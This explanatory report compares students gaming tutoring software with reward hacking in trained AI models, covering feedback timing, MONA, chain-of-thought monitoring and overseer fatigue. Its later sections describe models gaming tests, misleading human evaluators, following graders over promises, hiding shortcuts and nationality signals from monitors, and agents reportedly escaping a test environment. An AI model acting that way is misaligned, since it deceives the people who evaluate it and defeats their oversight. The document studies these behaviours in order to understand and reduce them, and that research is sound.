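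The closest parallel between human learners and AI models is that both can be trained with help and then tested without it. GPT Base's users practised getting answers from a chatbot, then sat an exam that required them to produce answers alone. Training a language model with a hint makes a successful solution more likely when the model is given both the question and the hint, but may not make it more likely when the model is given only the question. Help that selects actions can cause a similar problem. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), a study of programming agents, warns that picking the best action at every step produces training examples unlike anything the model would do by itself. In that study, giving the model one hint at the start and letting it work through the rest produced better results.

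Ordinary RLHF avoids this mismatch between training and use because people give preference labels only after the model has responded. More frequent labeling therefore shouldn't make a model dependent on help, but adding hints to its prompts or correcting its actions partway through a task might.

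## How students game tutoring software, and what reduced it

The Turkish students who copied solutions had a chatbot that would write out whole answers. Tutoring programs usually give hints in stages and require the right answer before students can move on, but students have found ways around both. This is the classroom counterpart of reward hacking in trained models. In *Gaming the System*, the education researcher Ryan Baker defines the students' behaviour as trying to succeed at a task by "systematically taking advantage of properties and regularities in the system" instead of thinking about the material.

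Gaming has two main forms. In one, a student guesses quickly until the program accepts an answer, for example by entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn or clicking every box in a list. In the other, the student skips through the hints without reading them to reach the last one, which gives the answer. A student who asks for a hint too soon but then thinks about the hint is not gaming. Baker traces the first report of the behaviour to 1973, when students worked at teletype machines.

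### What observers saw in class

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. Two observers watched the students in an order fixed before class, so that dramatic behaviour would not draw their attention. They watched each student for 20 seconds at a time while appearing to look at someone else, and made 563 observations, about eight per student. The students took a test before and after using the tutor.

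| Behaviour | Share of time | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Talking about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary behaviour, such as reading a magazine | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

Only the correlation for gaming was statistically significant. It was about as strong as the correlation between students' first and final test scores, and it weakened only to −0.34 after the researchers adjusted for the first test and general achievement. If students learned less only because they spent less time working, chatting should have hurt their learning at least as much as gaming did.

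The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on the final test, while students the observers never saw gaming scored 78%. But the eight had started far behind, with 8% on the first test against 49%. A fairer comparison is with the 24 students who started equally low but were never seen gaming, and they scored 68% on the final test. That gap of 24 percentage points is large, but it could be chance because one group had only eight students (p = 0.10).

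The measure of gaming was also rough. Observers recorded gaming in 3% of 563 observations, or about 17 times, and they saw 17 students gaming, so they probably caught most of them only once. Random error of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation between gaming and test scores may be stronger than −0.38. The error also makes the list of the eight heaviest gamers unreliable.

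A correlation can't show that gaming caused the low scores. Students may game on the steps they find hardest, and so miss the practice they most need. Or they may care more about finishing than understanding, in which case they would learn little even from a program they couldn't game. Baker and colleagues could not choose between these explanations. They thought a third, lack of interest, was unlikely because the heaviest gamers spent no more time than other students on chatting and other distractions. To decide between the first two, researchers would have to remove the opportunity to game and see whether the same students caught up.

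### Why students game

Students game some lessons much more than others. Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues (2025), in *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming*, describe an earlier study that compared 22 Cognitive Tutor lessons on 79 features. One group of related features, several of which made lessons abstract, ambiguous or hard to understand, accounted for 29% of the variation in gaming. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, report that interface features explained up to 56% of the variation, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. With 79 features and only 22 lessons, some of that fit could be due to chance.

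In *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) found no gaming on about three quarters of the problems in a homework program. Students gamed more on multiple-choice questions than on questions with numeric answers. A student who tries four options in turn needs 2.5 attempts on average, while a numeric answer is harder to guess because there are many more possibilities.

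Gaming is more closely associated with frustration than with general disengagement, according to research reviewed by Vanacore and colleagues. In their own data, students were more likely to game if they had low scores on the state mathematics test, reacted negatively to mathematics, were confident with numbers, or had rushed through the tests given before the program began. The researchers suggest that weak but confident students may turn to gaming after failing unexpectedly. Anxious students gamed less, perhaps because they worked more cautiously.

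Some students may game because they struggle with the reading rather than the mathematics. Khanna and colleagues studied 3,361 students using MATHia, the current version of Cognitive Tutor, and found that students with lower predicted reading ability tended to game more (a correlation of −0.35). Students also gamed more in lessons with substantial text (19% of the time) than in lessons without it (15%). But the researchers predicted reading ability from how students performed in an introductory lesson in the same program. A student who guessed and clicked through hints in that lesson might have looked like a poor reader, which could inflate the correlation.

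Shortening the text may not help. Among lessons with substantial text, those with more words had less gaming, possibly because the extra words gave students useful context. Baker's group had found a similar pattern in the 22 lessons but at first misreported part of it. The *Erratum* by Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues explains that lessons with little text had more gaming, but those with no text had less than this trend would predict.

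An experiment with 8,036 MATHia students tested whether clearer wording reduces gaming. Among better readers, gaming fell slightly, from 8.4% to 7.6%. It did not fall among the weakest quarter of readers, even though they mastered the rewritten lesson 13% more often and in 30% less time.

To learn what students think about while gaming, Zhang and colleagues asked ten university students to think aloud as they solved chemistry problems with a tutoring program. They divided the records into 117 clips of eight actions each, and two coders judged that 39 contained gaming. The students spoke an average of 105 words in those clips and 74 in the others. They read or repeated information from the program in 46% of the gaming clips and 24% of the rest.

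Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaming can take mental effort, but of a reactive kind. Students who were gaming tended to read a hint and immediately try what it suggested, or notice an error and immediately try something else. When they weren't gaming, they more often planned before acting. This fits the link with frustration better than the idea that gamers have stopped paying attention. The evidence is weak, though. Some of the extra words may be hints that students read aloud, and the difference in planning (21% of gaming clips against 27% of the others) amounts to two or three clips.

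### Making gaming harder

Baker recalls that telling students to stop gaming the software worked for a colleague who brought them into a laboratory, but that in classrooms students typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away.

Early tutors gave the answer on request. Designers replaced it with a series of hints, partly because students overused it. Some programs later added a pause between hints. Vanacore and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment that combined a ten-second pause with advice to ask for hints only when necessary. Students asked for fewer hints, but their overall performance did not improve. The students who knew least may have benefited, but the sample was too small to be sure.

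Pauses also affect students who use hints properly. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) notes that measures to block gaming made help less useful to these students, and that gamers found new ways to game the software.

Students must master a topic before moving on, and the program counts only the first attempt at each step, so a student who guesses wrong gets more problems. This should discourage guessing, but a patient student can get around it too. In the 2004 study, the tutor eventually ran out of new problems and reused old ones, whose answers the student had already seen. Teachers also moved students to the next lesson to keep them from falling too far behind the class.

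In two other experiments, students saw graphs of their own behaviour, and gaming fell. Neither experiment measured learning, so the students may just have found a less visible way to avoid the work.

The most promising remedy in Vanacore and colleagues' review is an animated dog that Baker's group tested in 2006. It looked pleased when students made an effort and frustrated when they gamed. Students who had gamed part of a lesson also got extra exercises on that material. They gamed less and did better on a later test than students without the dog. The experiment tested the dog's reactions and the exercises together, so it doesn't show whether the reactions were necessary. The exercises more likely caused the gain in learning, because they made students practise what they had skipped.

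Changing the activity can also help. Khanna and colleagues cite an analysis of Decimal Point, a mathematics game, in which reduced gaming statistically accounted for all of the game's benefit to learning. Such an analysis relies partly on correlation, since students who gamed the software less may also have tried harder in other ways.

### Detecting gaming, and how detectors age

A program that gives extra exercises only to students who game has to recognise gaming. Developers usually have people read short records of students' actions and label each record as gaming or not. They then train a model to predict the labels from features such as the time between actions, the number of recent errors and the use of hints.

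Collecting new labels is expensive, so developers may keep using a detector for years while the program and its students change. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of detector on Cognitive Tutor records from 2005 and tested them on MATHia records from 2021. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen clip with gaming than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

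| Type of detector | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The decision tree, the simplest method, worked almost as well after 16 years. The random forest did no better than chance. XGBoost, a newer method that combines many trees, did worse than chance: given one clip with gaming and one without, it gave the higher score to the clip without gaming two times out of three. It had been among the best methods when the training and test data came from the same year, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

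A change in the program probably explains part of the failure. The tutor distinguishes common mistakes, which it can explain, from other errors, and its list of common mistakes had changed since 2005. The older XGBoost detector relied heavily on this distinction, while the decision tree used a broader mix of information. Levin and colleagues could not separate the effects of the new software from those of changes in student behaviour. The 2021 test had only 31 clips with gaming, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the three large drops are too big to be due to chance.

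Even a detector that isn't outdated can wrongly flag many students, because gaming is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips contain gaming, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag 40 clips correctly and 95 incorrectly, so 70% of its flags will be wrong. This may have happened in the MATHia reading study, which used a detector from Levin and colleagues' work. The detector flagged 15% to 19% of students' activity as gaming, while people reading the 2021 records had found gaming in only about 5%. Comparisons between groups of students may still be sound, but the overall rates look too high.

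### How gaming misleads the student model

A tutor uses students' answers to estimate what they know, so gaming can make the estimate too high or too low. In the earlier worked example, two correct steps raised the estimated probability that a student knew a rule from 0.50 to 0.96, enough to count as mastery. If the program gave full credit for answers copied from the last hint, a student who didn't know the rule could reach the same estimate. If a student who did know the rule guessed carelessly and got the first step wrong, the estimate would fall from 0.50 to 0.20, and the program would assign unnecessary practice.

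The Cognitive Tutor of 2005 guarded against copying by treating any request for a hint on the first attempt as an error. This also penalised students who needed only a small reminder. Levin and colleagues report that by 2021 MATHia counted only the final hint, which gave the answer, as an error. A correct answer after the first hint raised the estimate of the student's skill as usual, and a correct answer after an intermediate hint left it unchanged.

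Gaming can also affect predictions about other students, because developers fit student models to records from many students. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, added simulated gaming to real records from two tutoring programs. They trained three kinds of student model on the altered records and tested how well each predicted answers in unaltered records.

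Simulated random guessing reduced the models' AUC by an average of 15.2%, which would take a model from 0.75 to about 0.64. Simulated hint abuse reduced it by only 1.8%, and trying answers in order had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models can treat regular patterns like these as ordinary variation in learning. However, a model may predict the next answer well while being wrong about why the student gets it right, and they did not measure errors in the estimates of what students knew.

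The 15.2% figure probably overstates the damage in a typical class. It is an average across tests that altered 5%, 25% and 50% of the records, and the drop was two to three times as large at 50% as at 5%. The simulation also changed correct answers to wrong ones, whereas real students who guess are sometimes right.

### What delay costs everyone else

Both forms of gaming depend on immediate, unlimited feedback. A program could prevent them by accepting one answer per problem and withholding feedback until the end of the problem set. Vanacore and colleagues tested this with 779 students, who worked through nine half-hour sets of algebra problems in ASSISTments. Half could ask for hints and try again until they were right. The others got one attempt at each problem and could see their results and the hints only after finishing the set.

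Nobody in the delayed group could game, so the researchers couldn't observe who would have. They worked out how gaming related to earlier test scores, attitudes, teacher and school in the other group, then used those relationships to estimate each delayed student's tendency to game. They could then compare similar students under the two schedules.

| Tendency to game | Effect of immediate help on algebra score, in standard deviations |
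|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +0.18 |
| Second quarter | +0.09 |
| Third quarter | +0.03 |
| Highest quarter | −0.02 |

The students least likely to game the software gained most from immediate help, and there is a 93% probability that this benefit shrinks as the tendency to game rises. Vanacore and colleagues suggest that likely gamers may benefit from delayed help, but the effect was only 0.02, so it is safer to say that delay did them little harm.

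The classroom observations left open why students who tend to game score lower, and the trial suggests that most of the difference comes from something about them other than gaming. With immediate help, each additional point on the scale of gaming tendency went with an algebra score 0.48 standard deviations lower. With delayed help, which gave students no opportunity to game, the figure was still 0.37, about three quarters as large. Students could still rush through the delayed problems, however, so the trial did not remove every way of avoiding thought.

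Delaying help for the whole class is therefore a poor remedy, because it harms students who use feedback well and hardly helps those who game the software. Vanacore and colleagues propose withholding immediate help only from students whom a detector flags as gaming, but they have not tested this and warn that it could frustrate those students. It would also take useful feedback away from every student flagged by mistake. Extra exercises on the skipped material seem a better first response, because a student who gets them by mistake loses a few minutes, although too many may put some students off finishing the assignment.

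## How trained models exploit their evaluators, and whether timing changes it

Students who game a tutor usually know they are avoiding the work. A language model can do something similar without intending to, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that causes the evaluator to make mistakes.

Suppose a model often gets a hard question wrong and defends half of its wrong answers with a plain explanation and half with an explanation that includes an invented quotation. Evaluators approve the plain explanations 30% of the time and the ones with invented quotations 60% of the time. If training compares each result with the average of 45%, the invented quotations get an average signal of +0.15 and the plain explanations get −0.15. The model will then invent more quotations without giving better answers, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

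Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to the use of one score for many qualities. A flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and an invented one the same score, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Optimising harder for the score makes this worse by pushing the model towards unusual outputs, where the score is least reliable.

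Models can still come to exploit their evaluators intentionally later in training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained programming models against an incomplete set of tests and kept a complete set to measure real success. When asked to sort a list at training step 20, the model sorted it. At step 40, it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, which passed the tests, and in its reasoning, it described this as a correct solution. By step 140, its reasoning included both that the trick did not solve the problem and that it would probably pass the tests, and the model submitted it anyway. Over the whole run, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%.

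### People who approved wrong answers

RLHF can also teach a model to fool people, who are harder to fool than a few unit tests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models of about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

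The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The researchers counted how often people approved wrong outputs, using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

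| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

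The models barely improved at either task, so a developer who relied on approval would have seen progress that was mostly not real. With the first reward model, the share of people's judgments that were wrong rose from 43% to 58%, which is worse than chance.

After RLHF, the reading model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs had become harder to read, and they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the program from before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set, while the program from after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly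 more tests.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the output was actually correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so errors in the training score, rather than reinforcement learning in general, probably caused the misleading behavior.

These models are now old, and the study doesn't show how often current ones mislead people. More recent tests measure cheating on automatically scored tasks instead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from 25 scenarios by Gray Swan, an AI security company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2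 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This spread suggests that developers can do a lot about reward hacking, but the figures don't show whether the timing of feedback contributed to the differences.

### Models that follow their grader

A model can learn which outputs score well without representing the evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for something more specific called reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, an automated evaluator, will reward. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

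Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers avoided the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested.

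Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version's difference came mostly from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which nearly stopped the lying. The belief that it rewarded finishing hardly changed the late version's behaviour, because that version was already breaking the promise about as often before it saw any documents.

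Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents gave two of those other authorities conflicting preferences, behaviour changed comparatively little during training. On short coding tasks, the method also correctly identified which authority the researchers had deliberately trained a model to please.

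The result may not apply to every model. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it that found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had too little relevant training, or the tendency may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3.

### What more frequent feedback changes

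The late version of o3 had received more training than the early one, but not necessarily more frequent feedback. Neither this study nor the one on misled evaluators varied the feedback schedule. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for separating the pressures that make a trait more common in training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward, so variety might matter more than timing.

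Still, more feedback gives a policy more chances to find an evaluator's weak points. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trick that earns an undeserved high score. In Google DeepMind's online method, the reward model scored 2,048 responses in each round, while the evaluator compared 64 pairs, or 128 responses. After ten rounds, there is about an 87% chance that the reward model has scored at least one response with the trick, and about a 12% chance that the evaluator has seen one. Once the trick earns a high score, training makes it more common.

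More frequent human feedback also gives labellers more chances to catch the trick, but this helps only if they can recognise the error. If they do, fresh labels can lower the trick's score before it spreads. Otherwise, the new labels reinforce it.

Giving labellers more time should help them recognise errors, but it may not be enough. In the reading task, the first reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, and the trained model still misled the hurried evaluators more often. The researchers didn't test whether unhurried evaluators would have caught the errors at the end.

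A better evaluator introduced late in training may only suppress the cheating. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the loopholes in their tests, models moved to those that still earned rewards. When the researchers switched to the complete tests, cheating declined, but the models could still explain, when asked, how to exploit the old tests. Cheating quickly returned when the researchers brought back the old tests. A schedule that alternates careful and careless evaluation could preserve the ability to cheat in the same way.

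### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch cheating that the answer alone would not reveal. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an OpenAI paper, showed that a weaker model could monitor this reasoning effectively. Developers can also use the monitor as a source of feedback in training, penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut. The paper reports that this produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was light.

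With more pressure, the penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning the shortcut instead of avoiding it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
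- Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. It still mentioned about 64% of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor, but less so than before. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a likely cause of the drop. However, one small run is weak evidence of how fast concealment would develop in a larger model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

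Feedback on each step of a model's reasoning therefore carries a risk that feedback on answers does not, because training on the reasoning makes it less reliable as evidence for any monitor that relies on it. Step-by-step feedback can still locate a mistake sooner, as the algebra tutor does.

### Approval before the outcome

Researchers disagree most about timing when models act over many steps. In Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback, evaluators see a simulated outcome before they judge, so a shopping assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue almost the opposite in *MONA*. They propose that people judge each step before its outcome, and that the outcome not affect the step's score, because they are concerned that models will manipulate the outcome itself.

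MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it:

credit = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after, and so on

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

credit = reward now + approval

Training optimizes each step only for its immediate reward, but the overseer considers long-term effects when judging the step. A model can still learn a long plan if the overseer understands why each step helps. The model gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is to make a later evaluation easier to exploit.

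In one of the test environments, a model first writes tests for a programming problem and gets a score for their correctness but not their thoroughness. It then writes a program and gets a score for passing its own tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, crediting the thorough tests with 1.5 and the trivial tests with 1.9, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, which removes the advantage of trivial tests but doesn't reward thorough ones.

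### How MONA did in its tests

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on this task both ways, scoring its work the same way each time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to earn high scores by writing trivial tests, but its programs did badly on a separate, thorough set of tests. Under MONA, the model scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

In another environment, the model had to judge loan applications without considering nationality. It rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

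The model with ordinary training learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the rewrite. For one applicant, who earned $355 a year more than they spent, the rewrite was favourable when they were Welsh (a "very low debt-to-income ratio") and unfavourable when they were English ("very little disposable income"). The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but the decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities, so the model must have been using them. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference to its results.

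This concealment had a different cause from the concealment in Google's run. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information, probably because it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to send itself hidden signals, but not that a penalty makes it hide them.

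The third environment was a grid in which an agent earns one point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead uses one block to obstruct the camera, then pushes both into the hole. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating route takes 30 (again invented values), the honest route earns 0.90 and the cheating route earns 1.70. The MONA agent did not learn to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to succeed, but even with a lot of error, some planning distance let it do well without cheating.

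These tests had only two steps or took place on a toy grid, and the researchers built a multi-step cheat into each one. The results are good evidence for the mechanism, but much weaker evidence of how MONA would perform in a task with hundreds of steps, where an overseer may struggle to judge whether any one step is useful.

### What MONA gives up

The overseer can approve only actions that seem useful in advance, so MONA discourages unexpected strategies, whether good or bad. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation when preventing a harmful strategy matters more than finding an excellent one.

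MONA also needs more frequent feedback, with a judgment on every step. A reward model could supply most of the judgments, but it would introduce its own errors. The designer must also choose steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate each one accurately and the model can't do serious harm within one.

A model can still cheat within a single step. In the programming environment, it could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about the step being judged. MONA removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but not bad behaviour that a model already has.

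In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, because those systems could do only limited harm and monitoring was probably enough. That advice looks dated now that, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MONA is meant to discourage many-step strategies of this kind, though nobody has shown that it would have prevented this one.

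### When to judge before the outcome and when to judge after

Hindsight is most useful when the evaluator can't tell whether a claim is true until later. The customer in the earlier television example believed the chatbot's false claim until after the purchase. If that customer gave the approval, MONA would reward the lie, because the lie takes only one step.

But a reviewer with the shop's product list could judge the answer instead of the customer, and could reject the false claim before anyone buys a television. The delay helps here only because it gives the evaluator information that the customer lacked.

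Evaluating in hindsight is dangerous when the model can influence what the evaluator will see. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by replacing the overseer's approval with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the result determined the rewrite's score. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. Training each step separately did not prevent this once approval depended on the outcome.

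Liang and colleagues' world model gives some protection against this, because it ignores the assistant's claims. But the assistant still influences which product the customer buys. As in the dishwasher example, hindsight feedback doesn't penalise it for leaving out a cheaper one.

Feedback in hindsight therefore suits advice whose consequences are easy to check and hard for the adviser to manipulate, such as whether a product has a certain feature. Approval in advance suits long tasks in which the model could alter tests, sensors or records, if the overseer understands the individual steps. A developer could use both in one system by having reviewers approve an agent's actions in advance and scoring its advice to customers on simulated outcomes. Neither schedule is safe if the overseer can't understand the steps and the model can also tamper with the outcome.

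### Students and models

Students and models both exploit predictable feedback, such as a program that accepts repeated guesses or a score based on two simple tests. When one exploit is blocked, both can find another, and both can return to the old one once supervision relaxes.

Frustration and a wish to save effort seem to explain much of students' gaming, but reward hacking requires neither. Cheating may even take a model more work than making an obvious mistake. The misleading programs were more complex than the earlier wrong ones, and the loan model had to adjust the tone of a whole summary. Remedies that address a student's feelings, such as the animated dog that looked frustrated, therefore have no obvious counterpart in training a model.

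Students who game a tutoring system usually learn less as a result, and an exam that they can't game may show this. Training doesn't penalize a model for reward hacking, and if the final evaluators have the same weaknesses as the training score, they will count the hacking as improvement.

Delaying feedback stops students from guessing repeatedly at one problem, but a model learns across many problems, and its developers can apply a score to the stored text whenever the score arrives. If a score rewards a trick, the model learns the trick just as well when the score arrives late. Delay protects against reward hacking only if the evaluator learns something in the meantime that the model could not influence.

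## What happens to human judgment when people are asked too often?

Fresh labels help catch a model's tricks only if the people who give them are still judging carefully. Overseer fatigue is the decline in care, accuracy or willingness of people who have too much to judge or approve. It covers three separate problems:

- Attention fades during a long session.
- Approval becomes routine when almost every request is harmless, even for someone who is well rested.
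- Each request interrupts other work, which costs time even if the person's judgment stays perfect.

A break may restore attention, but it won't make dangerous requests less rare or interruptions shorter.

### Attention during a long session

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people on a long watch miss more and more of the signals they are looking for. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. In Mackworth's experiments, the decline was clear after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a phone call, or being told how well they were doing reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. The decline usually comes within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

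Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Reviewers may become more reluctant to reject items, or they may get worse at telling dangerous items from harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer gives every item a suspicion score and rejects anything above 1. Harmless items average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer then catches 84% of the dangerous items and wrongly rejects 16% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant and raises the threshold to 1.5, these figures fall to 69% and 7%. If the reviewer instead gets worse at telling the items apart, so that dangerous ones average only 1.5, the catch rate also falls to 69%, but wrong rejections stay at 16%.

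Klein and Feltmate describe experiments that support each explanation, and add that people may look away or daydream. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that much of the decline comes from a higher threshold, which depends on motivation and effort. If so, a bonus for each catch might help. But a reviewer who can no longer tell the items apart probably needs rest.

The results of vigilance experiments apply more directly to people who approve an agent's actions than to people who give preference labels. A labeller has to pick one of two outputs, so they don't have to decide whether a problem is clear enough to report. The signals in these experiments are also often brief, while a labeller can reread the text.

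### Annotators over several weeks

There is little direct evidence about fatigue in RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions change what labellers prefer, but present only a plan for testing this. They note that preference datasets usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload. Without these, nobody can check whether labels get worse during a shift. Metz and colleagues say exhaustion is one of the things that shape a person's feedback, and that work on human feedback in reinforcement learning often disregards such human factors.

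The closest evidence comes from a simpler labelling job. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement, measured by kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means two students chose the same label for about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

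In later batches, two of the three students also gave the same label several times in a row more often. They might have stopped thinking about each tweet, or the mix of tweets might have changed. The students sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but speed had no clear relationship with agreement.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. In the seventh batch, the average gap was over 20 days, and Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that tests and deadlines had made the students spread out their work. The students could not see each other's labels, but those working at the same time may have talked. Fatigue is only one possible cause of the drop in agreement,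 and agreement can fall without accuracy falling equally.

### When approval becomes routine

When hospital prescribing software warns that a patient may be allergic to a drug, doctors usually override the warning. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports that doctors override more than 90% of these alerts in current systems. In one study of two large medical centres, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

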